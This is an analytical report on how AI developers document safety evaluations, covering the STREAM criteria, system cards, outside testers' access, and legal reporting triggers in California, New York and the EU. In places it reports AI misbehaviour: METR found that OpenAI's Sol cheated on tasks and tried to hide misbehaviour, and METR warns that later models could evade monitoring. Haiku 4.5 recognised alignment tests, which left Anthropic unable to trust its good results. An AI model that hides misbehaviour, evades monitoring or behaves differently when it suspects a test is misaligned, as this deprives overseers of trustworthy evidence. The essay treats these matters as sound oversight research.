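Astra scored 48.4% on the 156 questions of TroubleshootingBench, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points and a 95% interval of 41% to 56%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each laboratory procedure supplied three questions and a model that understands the procedure may get all three right. An average can also hide a rare dangerous answer, so McCaslin and colleagues expect both the maximum and the mean score to be informative.

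A human baseline needs as much care as the model's score. Experts who are short of time or poorly motivated will score lower than they could, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The report should therefore state how much time the experts had, which tools they could use and how the testers motivated them.

The interpretation criteria cover how a developer gets from scores to a decision. The developer must state what evidence would have led it to a different conclusion and whether it registered this in advance. In McCaslin and colleagues' sample text on disagreements, three of a safety team's eight members disputed the risk rating, and the text explains how outside reviewers and the company's leaders handled their objections.

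Each criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. A test earns nothing if it misses the minimum, half a point if it meets the minimum, and a full point if it also meets all or most of the further requirement. Scorers grade every test separately, except on interpretation, which they grade once for the whole report. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all the criteria.

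To earn half a point on the sample-question criterion, a report must print one question with an answer. For a full point, it must also say whether the question is typical. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example of a pass, the question asks for a protocol to modify a pathogen. The pathogen and the modification are blacked out, but readers can see the four things an answer must cover and that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

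*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) discusses a report that falls short, Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic used 33 private questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but printed none of them. Readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a complicated procedure, so they can't tell how worrying a high score would be.

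A developer could get full marks under STREAM by describing a badly designed test in complete detail, so full marks don't show that the tests were good or that the model is safe. The detail would, however, let outsiders see the flaws. STREAM also counts only what appears in a single document, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that readers have to find in the original benchmark paper. This rule would penalize Google for dividing its material among several reports.

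### How published reports score

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded the report independently, and all three then settled disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

No report came close to full marks. On their best-documented tests, the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria and the Opus report 11 of 23. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria on a test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 on one with long written answers. Combining the best practice from all three reports would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully. This suggests the companies could improve their reports a lot by copying one another.

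Nobody met the other seven criteria. Besides sample questions, the reports lacked full details of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed a conclusion. Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI already used indicative thresholds internally and encouraged it to share more about them. The Astra card from September 2026 gives such thresholds for its biology tests, so the spring 2025 findings are a poor guide to current practice, at least on this point.

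One of the gaps kept readers from seeing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was near expert level. Google's chart compared it with earlier Gemini models and showed steady improvement, but gave no scores for human experts. When Reed and colleagues added these from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Their comparison is imperfect, because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

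The study is small and covers only one area of risk. All three authors had helped write STREAM, so they were judging reports by their own standard, and the companies had published before that standard existed. But the sample probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about these tests to compare.

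### Comparisons and trends

A developer can describe one test fully and still make a misleading comparison. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that collects results from many sources and checks whether readers can compare them. It replaces a benchmark's name with a path of up to five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced section of a test called MATH-500, within a collection by the company Artificial Analysis. A score for a different section could have the same label but not be comparable.

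The tool flags differences in set-up, cases where organisations report different scores, and missing settings, such as the prompt or the amount of reasoning allowed. It also notes whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. Where both a developer and an outside tester had reported a result, the developers had provided none of these settings and the outside testers had provided 16.6% of them.

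For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These cases may not be typical, and some gaps may reflect legitimate differences in set-up. Even so, a difference of a few points is weak grounds for ranking two models when the scores come from different companies.

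A report that shows a trend should keep the model version, settings and scoring the same at every point, or explain what changed, so that readers can compare the points. In its o3 report, OpenAI gave both o3 and the earlier o1 a score of 59% on virology troubleshooting, using a version of the test in which the model picks a single answer. By that measure, o3 was no better than o1. SecureBio later asked the models to find every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the o3 report, but a reader who relied on OpenAI's scores would have missed the improvement.

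Trends in transparency have the same problem. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the 2025 average as 41. IBM scored highest of the 13 companies, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

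In 2025, the researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* also mentions. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so much of the apparent fall comes from the choice of companies. The drop in companies' cooperation is better evidence of declining openness. Of those contacted, 30% agreed to submit a transparency report, down from 74% a year earlier.

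The index covers more than STREAM does, including training data, business practices and the effects of models in use, so a high score doesn't show that a company reports its biology tests well. The index does confirm that companies often leave out basic facts about their models. OpenAI, Google and four other companies scored zero on model information, the group of indicators that includes model size.

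### What outside testers need

Even a complete report leaves readers dependent on the developer's tests. Outsiders can check some results if the developer gives them suitable access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide such access into access to the model, information about it, and time.

With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, which can make measurements less noisy. With white-box access, testers can examine all the model's internal workings and train it further. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. They recommend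 deeper access and more information when capabilities have jumped or when a release decision depends on the results.

Testers also need a helpful-only model, because refusals can hide what a model can do. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. But removing refusals can make a model perform worse. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, so it is safest to test both versions.

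Outside testers often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days for Astra. Charnock and colleagues' longest category for testing time is more than 20 working days, which would let testers design new tests, fix faulty ones and repeat surprising results. METR's difficulties with Sol show why testers need time, since finding cheating requires a close look at individual runs.

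For Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version it called "railfree", the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. It also shared incidents from its internal use. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed Sol's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour, because this suggested OpenAI would notice worse problems too. But METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to evade monitoring. Astra, released less than three months later, did show far fewer faults in OpenAI's tests. METR says ruling out such evasion requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide.

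Finally, testers must be free to publish what they find. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR disclosed that the same terms had applied to its earlier study of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

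UA.News reports that Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control. This gives it more freedom to publish bad results. It still has ties to the industry. For example, it developed 12 new safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it also evaluates.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A sample question about weapons or a description of how testers bypassed a safeguard could help an attacker. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which then score well through memorization. Testers with wider access could leak commercial secrets or misuse a helpful-only model. Even the word probabilities from grey-box access can reveal details of a model's size and design. Arranging secure access also takes staff time.

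Most of these concerns justify withholding particular details rather than a whole description. A developer can black out the name of a pathogen, or publish one test question instead of the whole test. Charnock and colleagues propose a controlled interface that lets testers examine a model's internals without receiving the model itself. They also suggest temporary accounts, records of what each tester did and, for very sensitive documents, supervised reading rooms, all of which other industries already use.

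When details must stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers share them with an independent body, such as an AI security institute. If that body confirms in the developer's report that it has seen the material, STREAM doesn't penalise the omission. An auditor could, for example, read OpenAI's full internal report on Astra's safeguards and state publicly whether it supports the company's decision.

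Such a statement is useful only if the auditor has the expertise to judge the material and is free to publish an unfavourable conclusion. METR's agreement on Sol did not guarantee that freedom, though METR had no complaint about how OpenAI used its power. A contract for a voluntary audit could do so by letting the developer remove specified secrets but not veto the auditor's conclusions.

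## Which releases need a report under company policy and law?

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card. It beat some of OpenAI's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a system card (reprinted in AllSides, 2025). No law required a report at the time, so the decision depended on how OpenAI used the word "frontier", which had no agreed definition.

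### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

One day after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". Its examples of past releases were GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The list makes the decision not to publish findings on GPT-4.1 harder to defend, because it includes o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model, as well as Operator and deep research, which were agents for using a web browser and writing research reports.

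Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that system cards are the industry's main way of telling the public what safety testing was done. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important, since a more capable model can do more harm. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reports that the model scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software.

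OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, argued that the model added no new type of input or output, such as speech, and was no more intelligent than o3, the company's strongest reasoning model. GPT-4.1 also matched GPT-4o on OpenAI's standard safety tests.

This is a reasonable argument about catastrophic misuse. If OpenAI has tested a stronger model and found its risks acceptable, a weaker one with similar safeguards probably doesn't add much danger. But OpenAI released o3 and its system card two days after GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company could make the comparison when GPT-4.1 launched. The argument also concerns capability, which is a poor guide to behaviour. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported that when both models were fine-tuned on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave malicious answers to unrelated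 questions more often than GPT-4o did. That is weak evidence about GPT-4.1 without that fine-tuning, but customers could fine-tune the model.

OpenAI opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to release its internal safety results more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. The hub included GPT-4.1's scores on several standard tests, published a month after developers had started using the model. Such scores let readers compare models, but they don't explain why the company considered a release safe.

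### Reports that come late

Google and xAI each released a flagship model in 2025 and published a report only after people were using it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published its first, fairly thin model card about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later, after researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the lack of a report.

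A late report can still help people decide whether to keep using a model, but it comes too late for those who had to decide at launch. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the developer finished its tests before the release. Labelling a release "experimental" doesn't solve these problems. If a company's safety case for a trial depends on limiting who can use the model, the company can explain those limits when the trial starts.

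OpenAI published a preview version of the GPT-5.6 system card on 26 June 2026, when only selected partners had access, and the full version on 9 July. The preview already included the High ratings for all three models and a warning that testing would continue. An early card like this may need corrections, but it lets readers know what the developer believed when it opened access.

### What sets off a report under company policy

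The companies' frameworks mostly specify when a developer must assess a model rather than when it must publish anything. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires an assessment for any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not covered by existing safeguards. Examples include frontier models, major changes in how people can use an existing model, and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. Small models are therefore not exempt from assessment. But the framework's commitment to publish results applies to "major deployments", and OpenAI decides which ones qualify.

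OpenAI says its staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on the protections, and the Safety Advisory Group reviews both. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, so OpenAI's duties begin before there is a release to report on. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the company must publicly acknowledge the change.

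Anthropic's 2025 policy used more measurable triggers. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute in areas relevant to risk. It also required one when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as if the developer had used more hardware. The six-month rule was useful for families of models, because a series of small updates can add up to a large change without any of them crossing a threshold. Anthropic now also publishes its Risk Reports on a schedule, so it matters less whether a particular release counts as significant.

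Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it conducts a safety case review before the external launch of any model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels. In the review, the company has to show that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. A test result triggers the review, so Google must test a model before it knows whether the review applies. Neither Google's trigger nor Anthropic's depends on a model's name or price.

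All these policies leave room for judgement, and the companies can rewrite them. This flexibility helps when a test stops being informative, but it also means an outsider who thinks a company should have published a report can cite little except the company's own wording.

### Updates that keep the same name

OpenAI changed the versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, four weeks after the full GPT-5.6 card. ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex kept the July versions, so two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month. The update is 28 pages long, about a third the length of the July card. It gives the new versions the same risk ratings and refers readers to the earlier card for safeguard details.

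OpenAI reused or skipped some of the capability tests, and its reasons vary in strength:

| Area | What OpenAI did in August | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Critical level in biology | Ran two of three tests | Two results below the thresholds settled the outcome under a majority rule |
| Cybersecurity | Tested near-final versions of both models | It had added no training designed to advance cyber skills since then |
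| AI self-improvement | Ran no tests | Sol performed much like the July version on several measures of intelligence |

The first decision was logically sound under the majority rule, because the third result could not have changed the rating. But readers would have learned the most about whether Sol is approaching the Critical level from the skipped test, because Sol had come closest to the threshold on it. The July version had scored 0.529 on that test, against a threshold of 0.600. On the two tests that OpenAI did run, the August version scored 5.27% against a threshold of 30%, and 12.55% against 90%.

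The reasoning on cybersecurity is weaker because general training can improve a skill without anyone intending it to. The reasoning is still plausible for two versions so close together. OpenAI's explanation on self-improvement mentions only Sol, so readers have to assume it also applies to Luna.

The August tests show why an update needs some new testing even when its risk rating stays the same. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new Sol's replies complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT. OpenAI found the drop statistically significant but saw no increase in bad responses when it tried Sol with real users, and it promised to investigate the difference. Sol also did worse on gore and sexual content, although OpenAI adds a further filter against graphic sexual material in ChatGPT. A table that gave only the biology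 and cybersecurity ratings would have shown none of these changes.

Comparing scores across updates can be misleading. The July version of Luna scored 55.7 on HealthBench Professional and the August version scored 44.1, but Luna had not necessarily become worse at answering clinicians. OpenAI ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most people use ChatGPT that way. It compared the health scores with those of its earlier Instant models, and Luna's 44.1 was an improvement on GPT-5.5 Instant's 38.4. OpenAI tested dangerous capabilities at the highest setting instead, and both choices make sense for their purpose.

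OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the 7 October update for the next generation of models, has a section on alignment, which the August update lacked. The section includes tests of whether the models obey restrictions, heed warnings and avoid deceiving users. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*, the release again changed the models in ordinary chats but not those in Codex and Work.

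OpenAI's reports are becoming hard to follow. OpenAI covered one small model, GPT-6 Luna, in three documents within 37 days: an appendix to the Astra card on 22 September, the October update, and an addendum on 29 October, which is listed in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 26 October, covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, covers new versions of both Astra and Sol.

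OpenAI now publishes documents on far more than its frontier models. The same index lists documents on an image generator, a live conversation model and a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. As of late 2026, the company reports much more than its explanation for GPT-4.1 would require, but this reporting is still largely voluntary except where a law applies.

### California and New York

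California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A developer of such a model must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

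The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Only large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it. They can put all the required information about a model in a system card, so a company like OpenAI doesn't need a separate document for California.

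The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as certain ways a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These include help with biological weapons, and cyberattacks conducted without meaningful human oversight. The fall in Sol's score on self-harm conversations would therefore not belong in the required summary, even though it matters more directly to ordinary users than most of the biology results do.

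SB 53 would handle late reports better than cases like GPT-4.1. Under the law, a model is deployed when its developer makes it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A public launch would probably count even if the company called it experimental. If the law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, and both had exceeded the compute threshold, publishing their model cards weeks after launch would have broken it. It is harder to judge whether GPT-4.1 would have needed a report, because OpenAI has not published its training compute. OpenAI has not published that figure for GPT-5.6 Luna either, so outsiders can't check whether the law requires a report on it.

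The statute also doesn't define "substantially modified." One could argue that the August version of Sol qualified, since OpenAI called it more capable, or that it did not, since its dangerous capabilities had hardly changed. OpenAI published an update, so the question didn't have to be settled.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Unlike the signed law, the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly covered distillation, which matters for small models. A model distilled from a frontier model would itself have counted as a frontier model if the compute for its final training run cost more than $5 million. Other models would have counted only if they used more than 10²⁶ operations and their compute cost more than $100 million.

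### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers many more models than California's law, but makes less of the information public. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before then. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. In guidelines from July 2025, it suggested treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of California's threshold, and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

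Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, including the number of parameters and the training compute. Regulators can ask for this documentation, but the public can't. Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. Some open-source models have exemptions, but their providers must still publish the summary.

A public training-data summary is one of the few documents that a small model may have when its flagship doesn't. AIAL, a Dublin research group that studies AI accountability, found one for Luna but apparently none for Sol or Terra (*GPT-5.6 Luna*). The transition period might explain the difference if Sol and Terra descend from a model that OpenAI placed on the market before August 2025, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

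The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through society. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. Providers of these models must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

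The Commission's guidelines treat a model as beginning with its main pre-training run and count whatever the provider later builds on that run as the same model. The July and August versions of Sol could therefore be a single model, with documentation that OpenAI would have to keep up to date. A different company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

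Most developers can find the practical details in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a Model Report that describes the model, explains why its risks are acceptable and documents the evaluations and safeguards. They normally send it by the time they place the model on the market. For their most capable models, they also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is about to replace it. They publish only a summary, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

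The Code lightens these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have gone through the full process, or have been on the market before the Code, and the developer must know it well. The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer has no reason to expect materially different ways for the harm to occur.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
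- No known difference in design, capabilities, behaviour or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluators, and its developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report.

This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests, but a cheaper model doesn't qualify automatically. In the August update, Luna had the highest score of the models tested on tacit laboratory knowledge, at 82.97% with refusals counted as correct. If this were one of the relevant benchmarks and the gap from Sol were more than negligible, Luna would fail the second condition for biology. It might still pass for cybersecurity, where it scores lower than Sol on several tests. The third condition could exclude even a less capable small model if its safeguards are weaker than its flagship's.

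The exemption from publication is harder to justify than the exemption from outside testing. The argument that a small model is safer rests on a comparison, and a short public summary could give the benchmarks and scores behind it. Without that summary, readers can't tell whether a model meets all three conditions or its developer has interpreted them too loosely.

### Compute thresholds and a distilled model

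Whether a distilled model needs a report can depend on how the rules count compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens. By the rule *C* ≈ 6*ND*, the training takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both the California and EU thresholds. The developer then uses this model to write 10 trillion tokens of text and trains a new model with 20 billion parameters on them.

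Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, compared with six in training. The two costs of making the small model are therefore

$$6 \times (2 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{24}$$

for its own training, and

$$2 \times 10^{12} \times 10^{13} = 2 \times 10^{25}$$

for generating the text. Writing the training data takes almost 17 times as much compute as training on it.

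| What the count includes | Operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Training the small model | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Also generating its training data | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Also training the large model | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, and it counts an earlier model's compute only when the developer modifies that model. On the most natural reading, only 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations count for the small model, about an eightieth of the threshold. Its developer would not have to publish a transparency report for it, however capable it was. If the developer had instead cut down the large model and trained what was left, the result could count as a modification, and the original 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be added to its total. A developer's legal duties could therefore differ for two equally capable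 small models, depending on how it made them.

The EU comes closer to counting all the compute behind a model. A recital of the AI Act, which guides the law's interpretation, includes synthetic data generation in cumulative training compute. That puts the hypothetical model at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk. But the recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the model that wrote the data, so the result depends on how much text that model generated. If the small model still trained on 10 trillion tokens and the large model wrote fewer than about 4.4 trillion of them, the total would fall below the threshold. The Commission could then apply the systemic-risk rules to the small model only by designating it.

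Even New York's June 2025 bill, which explicitly mentioned distillation, might not have covered this model. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the final training run would take about 830,000 chip-hours and cost $1.7 million, well below the bill's $5 million threshold. Generating the data would cost about $28 million more, but it isn't clearly part of the "final training run". A legislature could better cover capable distilled models by also counting the cost of generating the data, or by using test results as a second trigger for reporting.

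If a law uses test results to decide which models it covers, a developer has to run the tests before anyone knows whether the law applies. Compute is easier to measure in advance and harder to dispute afterwards, and it works reasonably well as a first filter for flagships. For small models, though, it can be off by a factor of a hundred or more as a measure of the effort behind their abilities, as this example shows.

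### How much a small release should require

One argument for lighter reporting duties is that a weaker model with the same safeguards adds little to the risk of a catastrophe if a stronger one is already available, and testers' time is better spent on the stronger one. OpenAI said in 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. If each improvement needed an eighty-page report, the company might hold back updates that make a model safer, and readers would struggle to find the important changes.

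There is also a good case for requiring some reporting at every release. A developer can't know that an update changed little until it tests the new version, and Sol's results on self-harm show that such tests can reveal unexpected problems. Small models also reach many people. Since October 2026, free users of ChatGPT have received GPT-6 Luna while paying users get Sol, according to the Free Press Journal, and OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. A fault in Luna's health advice or its replies to teenagers could affect more people than the same fault in the flagship.

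These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different risks. The first is strongest for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the danger depends largely on the most capable model available. The second is strongest for everyday harms, which grow with the number of users. A developer could reasonably reuse a flagship's weapons results for a small model, provided the comparison was sound, and still test how the small model itself behaves with vulnerable users. The August update roughly follows this approach, although OpenAI could have explained more fully why the older results still applied to Luna.

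Covering every release this way would take little work in the easiest cases. For GPT-4.1, OpenAI had already run its standard safety tests and had a reason to think the model added no serious new risk. If it had published those results and that reason in a few pages on 14 April 2025, critics could have argued about the evidence instead of about whether the model was "frontier".

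## How do developers report on their smaller models?

Developers have four main ways to report on a smaller model. They can give it its own system card, as Anthropic did for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. They can cover it in the flagship's card, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. They can put its results in an appendix, or they can refer readers to a larger model's report and test only what seems likely to differ.

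Most reports mix these forms. Anthropic published 39 pages on Haiku 4.5 but referred readers to the card for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of the methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers a whole family of models, with an appendix for the standard safety tests of the three smallest versions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is seven pages long, and for some dangers xAI reused its assessment of the flagship, Grok 4. Readers can therefore judge a report better by the tests it lists than by its form.

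| Kind of test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Smaller GPT-5 versions | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Included | Included, in the appendix | Included |
| Instructions hidden in outside content | Included | Not in the appendix | Shortened: one benchmark |
| Honesty and alignment | Shortened: mostly automated | Shortened: factual accuracy, but no deception tests | Shortened: lying, flattery and political bias |
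| Biology and chemistry | Shortened: automated tests only | Shortened: safety of answers tested for one mini version; outside tests on the larger model only | Shortened: question sets only |
| Cybersecurity | Shortened: a subset of tests | Included for one mini version | Shortened: two benchmarks, with part of the assessment carried over |
| Autonomy or AI research | Shortened: one coding test | Shortened: no outside study | Omitted |
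| Government testing before release | Omitted | Omitted: larger model only | None reported |

### Lighter testing for a lower safety level

When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it graded its models by AI Safety Level (ASL), with higher levels requiring stronger safeguards and security. It had released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 at ASL-3. For Haiku 4.5, Anthropic set out to show that the model lacked the capabilities that call for ASL-3, so the lighter ASL-2 protections would be enough. In biology, it asked whether the model could significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon.

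Anthropic used only automated tests to decide which safeguards Haiku 4.5 needed. It held no trials with human participants, asked no experts to probe the model for dangerous knowledge, and gave low priority to tests on which models already scored near the maximum. It also skipped the government testing that earlier models had gone through, because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model. It took more care over elicitation, testing several versions of the model, including helpful-only ones, and publishing the results of the version that scored highest on most tests. A low score caused by poor elicitation would have led directly to weaker safeguards.

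Anthropic mainly compared Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 4, an older model it had released at ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.32 on virology troubleshooting, against 0.36 for Sonnet 4, and did slightly worse on three of four tests of laboratory skills. On one of two long virology tasks, Haiku 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4, scoring 0.76 against 0.60, while Opus 4.1 scored 0.85. On the other, it did much worse than Sonnet 4, scoring 0.17 against 0.58.

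Each task combines sequence design with protocol design, and the overall scores match the product of the two parts, apart from rounding. For Haiku 4.5, the products are

$$0.87 \times 0.88 \approx 0.77 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.19 \times 0.87 \approx 0.17.$$

The low score therefore comes from sequence design. On protocol design, Haiku scored 0.88 and 0.87, slightly higher than Sonnet 4's 0.86 and 0.84. Anthropic concluded that Haiku was not robustly capable of designing sequences, which fits the scores. But a reader who saw only the 0.17 would wrongly assume the smaller model was worse at the whole task.

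Anthropic concluded from the results as a whole that Haiku did not need ASL-3, which is plausible for a model that performed much like Sonnet 4. Its stronger claim that Haiku stayed "well below" the ASL-3 thresholds in every domain is harder to check, because Anthropic left the detailed biology thresholds to the Sonnet 4.5 card. It did give the autonomy threshold, which was solving 50% of a set of hard software problems, and Haiku solved 36.6%. In virology, OpenAI's 2026 cards use an indicative threshold of 31%, which Haiku's 32% would slightly exceed if both companies scored the test the same way.

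Anthropic had no formal threshold for cybersecurity, so it ran only some of its usual tests. Haiku solved 15 of 32 hacking challenges at least once in 30 attempts, and Sonnet 4 solved 22.

Anthropic also shortened its study of alignment. It had Sonnet 4.5 stage conversations with Haiku and grade 830 of them for signs of misaligned behaviour. Haiku did slightly better overall than Sonnet 4.5. However, in 9% of the conversations it speculated openly that it might be in a test, more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1. Anthropic also ran three elaborate scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, murder or fraud. Haiku behaved almost perfectly, but it recognised them as tests so often that Anthropic did not trust the good results and did not publish them in full.

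One way to investigate such doubts is to examine a model's internal workings. Anthropic had done this for Sonnet 4.5 but chose not to for Haiku, so that its specialists could concentrate on frontier models. Instead it relied partly on the internal study of Sonnet 4.5 and on that model's good behaviour in use. This omission weakens the report more than any other, because the examination could have addressed the doubt raised by less demanding tests.

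Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, nevertheless called Haiku the company's safest model yet by its automated measure of alignment. Anthropic was more cautious in the card, where it thought Haiku was probably a slight improvement on Sonnet 4.5 but was not confident in such a fine comparison because of the evaluation awareness.

### What a small model's own tests can reveal

Even a shortened set of tests can reveal behaviour that a developer would not expect from a larger model. Anthropic gave its models pairs of requests for opposing political arguments and checked whether the answers differed in length, tone or willingness to engage. In their default mode, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both gave clearly unequal answers 5.3% of the time. When Anthropic included runs with extended thinking, the rate rose to 10% for Haiku and fell to 3.3% for Sonnet. Most earlier models had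 not become less balanced when they reasoned for longer.

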